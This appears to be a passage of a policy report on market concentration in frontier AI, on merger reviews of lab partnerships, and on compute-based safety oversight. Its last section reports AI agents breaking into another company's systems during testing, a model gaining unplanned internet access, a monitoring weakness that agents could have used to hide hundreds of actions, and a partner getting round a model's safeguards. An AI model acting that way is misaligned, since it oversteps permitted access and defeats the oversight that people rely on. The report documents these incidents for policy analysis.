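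Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration has risen over time, because the busiest tenth of organisations account for a growing share of the ties. But they also report that the reciprocal of their HHI trended upwards, which on its own would suggest that concentration has fallen. It is therefore less certain that concentration has risen than that the ties are concentrated now.

### Concentration layer by layer

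How many firms can reach the frontier is a separate question from how those firms are linked. Akimitsu calculated or collected Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) values for each layer of the industry as of July 2026. US authorities treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The last column divides 10,000 by the HHI to give the number of equal-sized firms (or countries) that would produce the same value.

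| Layer | What the shares count | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Frontier models released in 2025, by organisation | About 490 | 20 |
| Model use | Activity on one routing platform, 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud | Revenue from cloud infrastructure of all kinds, 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | Suppliers' market shares | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Suppliers' market shares | 4,174 | 2.4 |
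| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC's share, about 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Most advanced lithography | ASML's share, 100% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Model developers, by country | Frontier models released in January–July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Gallium, by country | Output in 2025, 99% of it Chinese | 9,804 | 1 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and packaging joins the two. Lithography machines print circuits on silicon.

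The index's figure of twenty equal developers does not refute the claim that few firms can reach the frontier, because the index uses a broad definition of "frontier". Its data, from the research institute Epoch AI, include 164 frontier models for 2025 alone and cover far more than the handful of labs at the highest level of capability. The index also counts releases, so a lab that publishes ten small variants gets ten times the weight of a lab that publishes one leading model.

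The usage index comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. No provider had as much as a fifth of the activity. But OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they chose a service that makes switching easy, and they probably care more than most about price. The figures also leave out someone who uses the ChatGPT app or a bank that buys Claude through Amazon. Akimitsu therefore calls the index a proxy.

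Amazon, Google and Microsoft together earn 63% of cloud revenue, but much of that money pays for websites, databases and other ordinary computing. Their share of the capacity that can train a frontier model could be higher, or it could be lower now that SpaceX and specialist providers rent out so much of it.

Concentration looks very different when measured by country. China and the United States released nearly 90% of the 2025 models. The index value of 5,539 is uncertain because it is based on only 23 models from part of a year. But the index for 2025, when China released 79 models and the United States released 68, is just over 4,000, still more than twice the American threshold.

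Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration rises steadily from models towards raw materials. Measured by firm, it rises sharply, from 1,149 for model use to 10,000 for lithography. The comparison with minerals is less sound, because the figure for gallium, 9,804, counts China as one producer however many Chinese companies refine the metal. Models measured by country score about 4,000, which makes the step up to gallium much smaller.

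Like any HHI, these values leave out the ties between firms. If chips, cloud and models each had ten equal firms, every layer would have an HHI of 1,000, whether the firms were 30 separate companies or the same ten companies in all three layers. In the second case, a new lab would have to rent machines from its own competitors. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models, and each layer's index counts it separately. Labs can therefore depend heavily on each other even when the HHI for models is low.

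### Whether upstream monopolies can direct the labs

ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory. These companies are evidence against the claim that frontier AI has no chokepoint, at least if a chokepoint means an input that nobody can replace.

It is less clear whether these suppliers can tell a lab what to do. TSMC's chips typically go to a designer such as Nvidia, then to a cloud provider, and then to a lab. If TSMC objected to how OpenAI tested its models, it could refuse Nvidia's orders, but that would hurt every lab that uses Nvidia's chips. To single out OpenAI, it would need Nvidia and several cloud providers to track each processor and withhold it. It would also lose sales. The memory makers are in a similar position, and a customer refused by one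 could turn to the other two if they had memory to spare.

ASML has an advisory role at one lab, the French AI developer Mistral. It invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and received about 11% of the company and a seat on its strategic committee. ASML gained this influence as an investor. Its monopoly on lithography machines, which it sells to chip manufacturers, gave it no comparable position at OpenAI or Anthropic.

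The further upstream a supplier is, the blunter its power becomes. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics, in which a small rise in an input's price increases the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost:

percentage rise in product cost ≈ input's share of cost × percentage rise in input price

If gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip (an invented figure), a 10% rise in its price would add 0.01% to the chip's cost. If memory made up 30%, the same rise would add 3%. So a gallium producer can't put much gradual pressure on chipmakers by raising its price. It can stop selling, but that threatens everyone at once and gives no particular lab a reason to behave differently.

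Some of these chokepoints are also less permanent than they look. China processes 93% of the world's graphite but has only 32% of the reserves. Western refineries handle about a third of the world's alumina, the material from which producers extract gallium, but recover almost none of the gallium. They could add recovery equipment without opening a mine. Building a rival to ASML would be much harder, and Akimitsu doesn't suggest that merger law could create one.

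Electricity is also a bottleneck, but nobody owns the queue to connect to the grid in the way that ASML owns its designs. A new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect, compared with less than two in 2008, and that wait can determine who gets to build a data centre.

### Export controls

Unlike TSMC, a government can forbid sales to a particular buyer and punish intermediaries that evade the ban. Akimitsu cites a 2024 argument by Girish Sastry and colleagues that compute is unusually easy to govern because authorities can detect it, count it and deny people access to it, and because few companies make it.

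Both leading AI powers have used export controls. China required licences to export gallium and germanium from 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024. Gallium prices rose sharply outside China, though Akimitsu reports no halt in chipmaking. The US government decides which Nvidia processors may be sold to China. According to a December 2025 news report in data collected by Cen and colleagues, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, but only if Nvidia got permission to sell it the H200.

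Such decisions limit a lab's compute without touching how it trains or tests its models. A government that made each licence conditional on the buyer's safety practices would run into several difficulties:

- Export rules don't cover an American lab that rents American machines in the United States. Washington would need a different law to reach most of the labs in the grid.
- The upstream companies answer to different governments. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, so a strict condition would need several states to agree.
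- Labs and clouds already have large stocks of chips. A government that refuses new ones can slow a lab down, but the lab can go on using what it has.

Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Epoch AI's 2025 data, more than American organisations did, while American chip controls were in force. The controls didn't give the US government a say in how those 79 models were built. The best Chinese models might have been better still with unrestricted access to chips, but a count of releases isn't enough to tell. CSET suggests that controls also give Chinese developers a strong incentive to find approaches that need less of what they can't buy.

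### Evidence that the labs compete

Jing notes that the economist Jason Furman has called the market for large language models "fiercely competitive". If Furman is right, the links in the grid might not matter much.

Plenty of evidence supports him. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice its revenue for all of 2025, according to Hindustan Times. Older companies with far more customers failed to keep a five-year-old lab out of the market. Large buyers also have some bargaining power. Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reported, and the company warned investors that such customers could cut their spending.

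Changes of leader and falling prices are weaker evidence for the same view than people often assume. When one lab's model overtakes another's, both labs are clearly competing, but if the same few labs keep swapping places, the number that can reach the frontier hasn't grown. In May 2025, CSET listed six companies driving the American market for large models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six are still in it, and xAI is the main addition.

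Prices can fall without any competition if costs are falling. Suppose the price customers will pay drops in a straight line from $10 to zero as a seller sells more. A monopolist makes the most money by charging halfway between $10 and its cost per unit. At a cost of $4 it charges $7, and if better chips cut the cost to $2, it charges $6. Intense competition would force sellers to cut their price from about $4 to about $2. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the fall in price with the fall in cost, but labs don't publish the cost of serving each model.

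Open-weight models put more direct pressure on the leading labs. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable machines can run them without buying from the lab that trained them. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, and American developers for 33%. OpenRouter's customers are unusual, but that is still a large share to lose to competitors outside the American web of shareholdings. A closed lab that charges too much risks losing customers to a cheap open-weight model, and its backers can't prevent that by competing less hard with each other.

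In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) argues that open weights, cheaper computing and rented capacity make the market easier to enter but don't end dependence on advanced chips and large clouds. The performance gap between open and closed models was already narrowing in 2024, the latest year he cites. But downloading a model is very different from training its successor, so a company can avoid OpenAI's prices by running a Chinese model without becoming a frontier lab.

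The Chinese developers are a more serious problem for the claim that few firms can reach the frontier. Cen and colleagues' clustering method put DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei in one group, apart from the groups around OpenAI and Anthropic. The same group includes the United States, which the data treat as a separate actor. If the best of these companies count as frontier labs, there are more independent routes to the frontier than the grid shows, and nothing a Western regulator does to Amazon or Google would affect them. They aren't wholly separate, as ByteDance's plans for Nvidia chips show. How much they weaken the claim depends on how close their best models are to the leading models, which neither release counts nor usage shares measure.

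### Rivals with the same suppliers

Labs can depend on the same companies and still fight hard. There are signs that they do, and that they haven't agreed to leave each other alone. SpaceX bought Cursor, a coding tool that competes directly with Anthropic's Claude Code, even though Anthropic is one of SpaceX's largest customers. OpenAI threatened antitrust action against Microsoft, its biggest corporate shareholder, over commitments to spend money on Microsoft's cloud, according to Jing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a warning to investors that its business will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up AI research.

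Jing answers that labs also compete for compute, capital and talent, and that partnerships can distort this competition even while competition for customers looks healthy. The clearest example is chips. During a shortage, every processor that goes to Anthropic is one that OpenAI can't have, so their shared dependence on chips can intensify their rivalry. A new lab without a supplier's backing may lose the competition for chips before it has a product to sell.

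Competition between labs also does little to restrain a supplier they share. Suppose two labs each spend $60 on compute for every $100 of sales. If they use different suppliers and one supplier raises its price by 10%, its lab pays an extra $6 that the other lab doesn't. That lab may lose customers and buy less compute, which gives the supplier a reason not to raise the price. If both labs use the same supplier, both pay the extra $6 and neither gains an advantage. They can pass much of the increase on to customers, and the supplier loses fewer sales.

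Among the companies in the grid, this applies most clearly to Nvidia and TSMC. It applies less to the cloud providers, because a lab can move new work from one to another when there is spare capacity. A competition authority could test for it by comparing what suppliers charge for similar machines when a lab has a realistic alternative and when it doesn't.

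## Why merger law finds nobody in control

Competition authorities have reviewed many of the best-known partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers and have blocked none. Some partnerships gave the investor too little influence to count as a merger. Others fell outside merger law because the developer sold too little in the country concerned. Two authorities took up the Inflection deal and found no likely harm. Merger law would need one change to catch deals where the target is small and a different one to catch deals where the buyer stops short of control.

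### The steps of a merger review

An authority must establish that it may review a deal before it can decide whether the deal does any harm. It generally has to answer four questions:

1. Has one business acquired another, or part of one?
2. Does the acquisition give the buyer enough influence over the target?
3. Are the companies large enough locally, usually by turnover (yearly sales)?
4. Is the deal likely to reduce competition?

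If the answer to any of the first three is no, the review normally ends there.

A company can acquire a business without buying shares. The UK regulator, the CMA, treated Microsoft's licence-and-hire deal with Inflection as such an acquisition in its *Summary of phase 1 decision*. The law firm Linklaters, reviewing these cases in *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*, says the CMA gave heavy weight to the move of the core team and its know-how.

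UK law recognises three levels of control: material influence, which can come from a right to veto proposals; de facto control, the power to determine policy without a majority of the votes; and legal control, which comes with a controlling interest. The law firm Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* explains that the CMA can also review a move from one level to the next. But an investor can gain a good deal of power within a level without giving the CMA anything new to review. The CMA's deadline is four months from the deal or from the date the deal's material facts become public, whichever is later.

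Other jurisdictions set the bar in different places.

| Jurisdiction | Influence needed | Size needed |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Material influence | Target's UK turnover, or a combined 25% share of supply |
| EU | Control, meaning lasting "decisive influence" | Turnover worldwide and in the EU |
| Germany | 25% of the shares, or less with "competitively significant influence" | Turnover, or a price above €400 million for a target with substantial German business |
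| Brazil | Control, a large enough minority stake, or a joint enterprise set up by contract | R$750 million of Brazilian turnover on one side and R$75 million on the other |
| United States | None; any purchase of shares or assets can qualify | None for the prohibition itself, though larger purchases of voting shares need advance filing |

The EU sets the highest bar for influence. Its merger law requires "decisive influence", which a non-voting minority stake like Google's in Anthropic would rarely give, whereas the UK and Germany can at least consider such a stake.

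American law appears to have the widest reach, because the Clayton Act forbids any purchase of shares that may substantially reduce competition, whether or not the buyer gains control. It exempts purely passive investments. But companies generally don't have to notify the authorities before buying non-voting shares, so the government would have to find such a stake itself and then challenge it in court. So far the FTC has studied the partnerships without ruling on them. Vaithyanathan notes that the Senate separately asked Nvidia for information about its agreement with Groq.

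Germany and the EU each closed a case without judging whether the deal harmed competition. In November 2023, Germany's Federal Cartel Office found that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany when Microsoft first gained influence over it. Several EU states asked the European Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that national authorities can't refer deals they have no power to review themselves.

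### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) is the fullest public account of how an authority weighs influence. The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. It suspected that Microsoft's part in his return showed that the company had moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had not.

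It found plenty of evidence of material influence, from three sources:

- Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion. Its formal rights were mostly ordinary investor protections, but internal documents showed regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers. They also showed occasions when Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy.
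- Microsoft's exclusive supply of compute had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds.
- Microsoft held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and the contracts restricted how OpenAI could sell it. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with Microsoft's. The collaboration did not go ahead.

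The CMA removed most of the specifics from the public text at the companies' request, so outsiders can't judge how hard Microsoft pushed.

The companies' own accounts also call for caution. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, and later described Microsoft's leverage over five critical inputs. OpenAI was renegotiating its terms with Microsoft around that time, which gave it a reason to stress Microsoft's power. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence since 2019, but the admission carried little risk because the deadline for reviewing a 2019 acquisition had long passed.

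The CMA found too little evidence that Microsoft had de facto control over OpenAI. OpenAI had raised money from new investors, obtained compute elsewhere and made a deal with Apple. It had also added features to ChatGPT that work with Google Drive, which competes with Microsoft's file storage. Microsoft told the CMA that OpenAI had made that choice independently.

The CMA called Microsoft an "influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events of November 2023. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal, and it hardly spoke to the board afterwards. It heard about plans for the new board through Altman, and its views on them weren't decisive. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but said OpenAI's staff and executives also played an important part in his return.

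This argument is convincing for the dismissal, since a company that controlled OpenAI would probably have learned of it sooner. It is weaker for the reinstatement, where Microsoft's support may have been necessary, though not sufficient.

### Too early, then too late

The CMA had two earlier chances to look at Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. In 2019 it saw no reason to investigate, because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent it a briefing note about its $10 billion investment in OpenAI. The CMA again declined to investigate, because Microsoft had probably held material influence since 2019 and the new contracts hadn't changed that.

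Between those two dates, OpenAI released ChatGPT and Microsoft's investment grew from $1 billion to about $13 billion, yet Microsoft's level of influence was still counted as unchanged. The acquisition was therefore too old to review by the time it had become important enough to warrant a review.

OpenAI's new suppliers then weakened the remaining case. Six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced the end of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new capacity. It also let OpenAI build capacity with others, which allowed for Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. The CMA gave particular weight to these changes. It also considered that new investors and a bank credit line reduced OpenAI's financial dependence on Microsoft.

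The CMA considered only whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI at the time of the decision. It never settled whether Microsoft had control in 2023, when it was OpenAI's only supplier. Companies under a long investigation can therefore change the outcome by loosening a contract. Doing so isn't necessarily an evasion, since the looser terms gave OpenAI real alternatives and brought rival suppliers real business. But the CMA obtained no binding promise that the terms would stay loose.

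TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported that some critics suggested government pressure to favour economic growth had guided the outcome. The missed deadline would have blocked a review of material influence under any government. The judgement about de facto control allowed more discretion, and the redactions make it hard to rule out such pressure.

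### Why the other reviews ended

Vaithyanathan writes that CADE, Brazil's competition authority, cleared three AI deals for lack of control, "the same grounds" as in the British cases. CADE's *Ata da 265ª Sessão Ordinária de Julgamento* (2026), the minutes of the session where it decided them, gives other reasons.

| Deal | Authority and date | Result | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | UK, May 2024 | Not reviewable | The agreements didn't make Mistral dependent on Microsoft |
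| Microsoft–Inflection | UK, September 2024 | Cleared | Reviewable, but Inflection's UK business was too limited for harm |
| Amazon–Anthropic | UK, September 2024 | Not reviewable | Anthropic was too small in the UK; the CMA left influence undecided |
| Google–Anthropic | UK, November 2024 | Not reviewable | No material influence; Anthropic's UK turnover was also too low |
| Nvidia–Run:ai | Brazil, May 2026 | Closed | Turnover too low |
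| Microsoft–Mistral | Brazil, May 2026 | Closed | Turnover too low |
| Google–Character.AI | Brazil, May 2026 | Closed | CADE saw grounds for concern but chose not to order a review |
| Microsoft–Inflection | Brazil, 2026 | Cleared | Turnover too low, but CADE ordered a review anyway and found harm unlikely |
| Amazon–Anthropic | Brazil, September 2026 | Closed | Turnover too low, and no joint enterprise |

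Including Microsoft–OpenAI, that makes ten British and Brazilian reviews. Three ended because the investor had too little influence, and four mainly because the target did too little business locally. The distinction matters because a review can end even when the buyer clearly has control. Nvidia bought all of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software manages AI computing, but Run:ai did no business in Brazil.

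In Brazil's review of Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, the competition authority CADE reports that the commissioner in charge, José Levi, found no control and no evidence of harm, and that Microsoft owned less than 5% of Mistral. However, CADE formally closed the case on turnover grounds. Mistral had only begun earning revenue in December 2023, according to TNOnline's *Cade arquiva investigação de parceria estabelecida entre Microsoft e Mistral AI*.

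The two British reviews of Anthropic had different outcomes even though the deals looked similar. Amazon and Google had each invested in Anthropic, supplied it with compute, resold Claude and obtained a right to consult its managers on significant business issues. For Google, the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concluded that these ties together fell short of material influence. Google had no votes and no board seat, and a large number of internal documents showed no other means of steering Anthropic.

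The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), a trade group whose members include Amazon, had urged it to find none, arguing that Amazon was buying a minority stake with no exclusivity and that Anthropic would remain a separate company. In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA said only that compute, resale and consultation rights could in principle contribute to material influence. It went no further because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies did not have a combined 25% share of anything they supplied.

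Size would be a much weaker defence today. In January 2025, the UK raised the turnover threshold to £100 million but also added a way to review deals by very large buyers that depends less on the target's sales. If even 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from the UK, its UK turnover for those six months would be about £120 million, above the new threshold.

The Google case also showed how little an authority may know about a deal. Google and Anthropic first signed the side letter containing the consultation rights, the term that most resembled influence, in October 2022. UK law doesn't require companies to notify most mergers, so the CMA didn't learn of those rights until April 2024, and then only because it was investigating Amazon.

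### Brazil's discretionary review of Inflection

Article 88(7) of Brazil's competition law lets CADE call in a deal that falls below the turnover thresholds. In May 2026, CADE used this power on Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Levi reasoned that an AI start-up's main assets are often its intellectual property and its skilled staff. Microsoft had licensed Inflection's intellectual property and hired almost all of its skilled staff, so in Levi's view the deal had the economic logic of an ordinary acquisition.

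*Microsoft-Inflection AI deal set for Brazil CADE fast‑track review* (Baumert, 2026) reported in June that Microsoft had formally notified CADE, Brazil's competition authority, of the deal. CADE then cleared it without restrictions, according to MLex's *Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification*. The review was real, but it came two years after the staff had moved. If CADE had found serious harm, it's hard to see what order could have undone the deal, since Inflection's researchers couldn't be forced to return.

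At the same session, CADE declined to use the power on Google's similar deal with Character.AI. TNOnline's *Cade arquiva investigação sobre aquisição de startup de IA de brasileiro* reported that the commissioner in charge, Camila Alves, thought an order would be neither convenient nor timely. She observed that Brazil has no lighter first step similar to the briefing notes companies can send to the CMA, so its only options are a formal notification or nothing.

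A likely reason for the difference is that Microsoft took nearly all of Inflection, while Google hired the founders and only some of the staff in its deal. The passage of time can't fully explain the difference, because the Inflection deal was older. Alves also worried that Google was repeating a pattern, and CADE ordered inquiries into Google's deals with two more start-ups, Windsurf and Hume AI.

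Outright purchases get a more ordinary review. CADE also cleared SpaceX's takeover of Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion in SpaceX shares, as Bucco (2026) reported in July in *Cade libera compra da Anysphere pela SpaceX*.

### Amazon and Anthropic, September 2026

CADE was due to decide on Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in May, but Levi asked for more time to investigate. It closed the case on 23 September 2026. Gazeta's *Cade arquiva investigação sobre parceria Amazon-Anthropic para IA generativa* gives two grounds: Amazon's minority investment didn't meet the turnover test, and the companies said that Anthropic's Brazilian revenue had stayed below R$75 million (roughly $14 million) in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

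The other ground concerned Brazil's rule on contracts that create a joint enterprise. Levi looked for a common decision-making body, a shared budget, mixed teams, jointly owned assets, joint prices, common sales targets and shared responsibility to customers. He found none of them. Although the same parties still made the decisions, he found "growing interdependence" and said that the arrangement had moved progressively closer to a joint enterprise.

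Amazon's defence resembled the argument that had helped Microsoft in London. Amazon listed Anthropic's dealings with Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX to show that Anthropic was independent. Each deal made Anthropic less dependent on Amazon, but several also tied Anthropic to another company that sells AI models.

Levi's vote leaves CADE free to look again if the relationship changes, and Alves stressed that closing the case gave the companies no immunity. CADE's acting president, Diogo Thomson, called the decision a precedent for future AI cases.

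### Does reviewing deals one by one miss what accumulates?

Vaithyanathan argues that authorities are looking for discrete acquisitions of control in an industry where power builds up through partial stakes, compute contracts and access to boards, so each deal can pass on its own. She adds that advisers openly treat the structure of a deal as a way to manage merger risk, so companies can use a precise legal boundary to decide where to stop. In her reading, OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft "never resolved into independence" but became a 27% stake for Microsoft with new contractual rights.

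Power can accumulate in one relationship over time, or across many relationships at once, and merger law copes with these differently.

Within a single relationship, the CMA can treat a series of transactions within two years as one event, and it can act when an investor reaches a higher level of control. These tools are imperfect, as Microsoft's thirteenfold increase in investment and Amazon's investments in Anthropic show. The CMA examined a $4 billion Amazon investment in 2024. In April 2026, Amazon added $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, according to Brasil 247's *Amazon amplia parceria com Anthropic e prevê investimento*. The UK review therefore covered about an eighth of what Amazon has now invested or promised.

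Vaithyanathan's conclusion about OpenAI is less secure. Microsoft has given up more of its exclusive rights since the CMA's decision. It still has a large financial interest, but it appears to have less influence over OpenAI's decisions. These changes are fairly consistent with the CMA's judgement on whether Microsoft was in control.

Merger law is much less useful when the ties run across several companies. Suppose a lab rents all its compute from one investor, which might well give that investor material influence. The lab then splits its compute equally among four companies, each of which owns part of the lab and sells a competing model. With each supplying only 25%, perhaps none has material influence. Yet the lab still gets all its compute from part-owners that compete with it. An authority that examines any one of the four will see the other three as evidence that the lab is independent.

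A merger authority that found nobody in control would be partly right, because a lab with four suppliers can refuse any one of them. Any concept of cumulative influence should account for that freedom. Four suppliers that compete for the lab's business don't jointly control it unless they act together.

Google's stake in Anthropic could harm competition even if it gives Google no influence over the lab, because it gives Google a reason to compete less hard. British, EU and German authorities start by asking how much power the investor has over the target, so they can miss this harm however they combine the deals. US law could in principle cover it, because a plaintiff doesn't have to prove influence.

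### The cost of a wider test

Vaithyanathan concedes that a test broad enough to identify dispersed influence would also catch ordinary investment. The Google decision gives some support to that concern, because the CMA noted that other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar consultation rights. If those rights had been enough to establish material influence, the CMA might have had to treat several unrelated investors as influencing Anthropic at once.

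Start-ups depend on investors who want information and a say in decisions, and many venture capital funds take board seats. Reviewing each investment would delay funding and take up the authorities' time, mostly to learn that a fund with no AI business of its own doesn't threaten competition. The delays would probably hurt small labs most, because they have the fewest other sources of money.

The objection is strongest against a test that counts influence alone, and weaker against scrutiny of investors that also supply the lab or compete with it, because few pension funds or venture firms do either. Such scrutiny would still catch some useful deals. Amazon told CADE that its money had helped make Anthropic a strong alternative to Microsoft, Meta and Google, and Anthropic's growth since then makes the claim plausible.

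### Were the authorities right to see no harm?

These deals may have done little damage, in which case it matters less that so many escaped review. Anthropic has grown very quickly with Amazon's and Google's backing, and OpenAI now buys from several of Microsoft's competitors. Mistral still trains its own models and has another strategic investor, ASML. Two authorities examined the Inflection deal on its merits and cleared it.

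That record supports the authorities more on Mistral, where Microsoft's small stake gave little cause for alarm, than on Inflection. The Inflection clearances are weaker evidence than they seem, because each authority looked at competition in its own country. Inflection had few British customers, but its disappearance as an independent developer affected how many teams worldwide might build a frontier model. A national review based on current sales can overlook that effect. Thomson similarly said that a company without revenue may still matter to competition, as TNOnline's *Cade adia análise de parceria entre Amazon e Anthropic* reported.

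The British and Brazilian authorities never decided whether the largest partnerships were harmful. The CMA wrote that its lack of jurisdiction over Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was not a finding that "no competition concerns arise". It made no finding on harm in either Anthropic case, and CADE left the question open for later when it closed the Amazon inquiry. These decisions therefore prove neither that the partnerships are harmless nor that merger law let something harmful through.

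Authorities can still act against what a company does, whether or not it controls another company. Vaithyanathan points to Meta, whose new WhatsApp terms restricted rival AI assistants. Brazil ordered Meta to suspend the terms in January 2026, and the European Commission ordered it to restore free access in June. Orders like these require an identifiable act, such as a refusal to supply or a discriminatory fee. If Google competed a little less hard because it owned part of Anthropic, an investigator might find no such act to prohibit.

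## What the pattern does to safety oversight

Competition law deals mainly with harm to customers and rivals. Safety oversight of frontier AI tries to prevent catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone attack critical infrastructure or one that its developer can no longer control. Oversight has to work before the damage happens, so someone must be able to find out what a lab is training and someone must be able to stop the training. Early proposals gave much of this work to the companies that supply compute.

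### Why oversight looked to compute

Anyone can copy an algorithm, and researchers can change jobs, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and the power to run them. Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceX rents to Anthropic, has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors and over 300 megawatts of capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 for governing AI through compute, partly because sites that large are hard to hide.

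Lennart Heim and colleagues extended the argument to cloud providers the same year in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They proposed that providers secure models and hardware, record who uses large amounts of compute, check customers' claims about it, and cut off customers that break the law. Banks do something similar when they verify customers and report suspicious transfers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already moved US policy in this direction. It required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ computing operations and called for cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

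These proposals work best when a lab trains on one provider's machines and the provider has nothing to lose by reporting, but Anthropic's arrangements meet neither condition.

### What suppliers can see, and what they would report

Anthropic divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Tom's Hardware found no disclosure of how much runs on each. If a lab spread a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations equally across four suppliers, each would see 5 × 10²⁵, and none would have anything to report under a reporting threshold of 10²⁶.

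That example is somewhat artificial, because chips working on one run constantly exchange data and engineers prefer to keep them close together. A lab is more likely to split the stages of development among suppliers. It might run the first and largest stage of training on one supplier's machines, reinforcement learning (in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success) on a second's, and safety tests on a third's. Each supplier could then see a complete stage without knowing what came before or after it.

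The lab still has complete records of its compute use, so a regulator with the power to demand them loses little except an easy way to check them. To confirm the lab's total compute use, the regulator would need figures from every supplier, and if one were missing, the rest would give only a minimum. Anthropic Direct complicates this further, because a reporting duty written for cloud providers might not cover a landlord that supplies only a building and electricity.

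A supplier that owns part of the lab also has a financial reason to keep quiet. If a report to the authorities pushed Anthropic's share price a tenth below the offering price, Amazon would lose about $29 billion on paper, more than Anthropic's average minimum payments to Amazon's cloud over two and a half years. Competition can instead encourage reporting, because SpaceX and Google might gain customers for their own models if a regulator held Claude back. A regulator could therefore receive too few reports from some suppliers and exaggerated ones from others.

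In June 2026, Amazon reported a problem with an Anthropic model despite its stake in the company. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the US government acted after a partner found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and that CNN had learned the partner was Amazon. *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Engadget, 2026) reported that other companies also gave warnings. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

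Amazon's report is good evidence that a large shareholder won't always protect its investment. But Amazon had other interests, because it resells Claude and sells competing models. It also found the problem in a finished model. Nobody has publicly shown that a cloud provider detected a dangerous training run from activity in its data centres, which the compute proposals relied on.

### Who could stop a training run

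Several parties could in principle halt a run that looked dangerous.

| Who | What they could do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Stop the run within minutes | May not notice the danger; bears the commercial cost |
| Board or trust | Order a stop, or replace the people in charge | Learns most of what it knows from management |
| Investors without votes | Object, or withhold money not yet owed | No authority over operations |
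| Suppliers | Switch off their own machines | Contracts, and the lab's other suppliers |
| Government | Order a stop and punish disobedience | Needs a law that applies and timely information |

Company management ordered the training pauses that were publicly reported in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also held back its largest planned run. It took both steps after some of its agents (models that can take actions on a computer) broke into another company's systems during testing, and after early signs that its next model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI stopped training again in September, when a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. It resumed training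 on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

OpenAI also made smaller stops routine. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Suppliers and shareholders could not respond that fast because they don't see the alerts. The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the activity it covers.

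However, management can only stop what it notices. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

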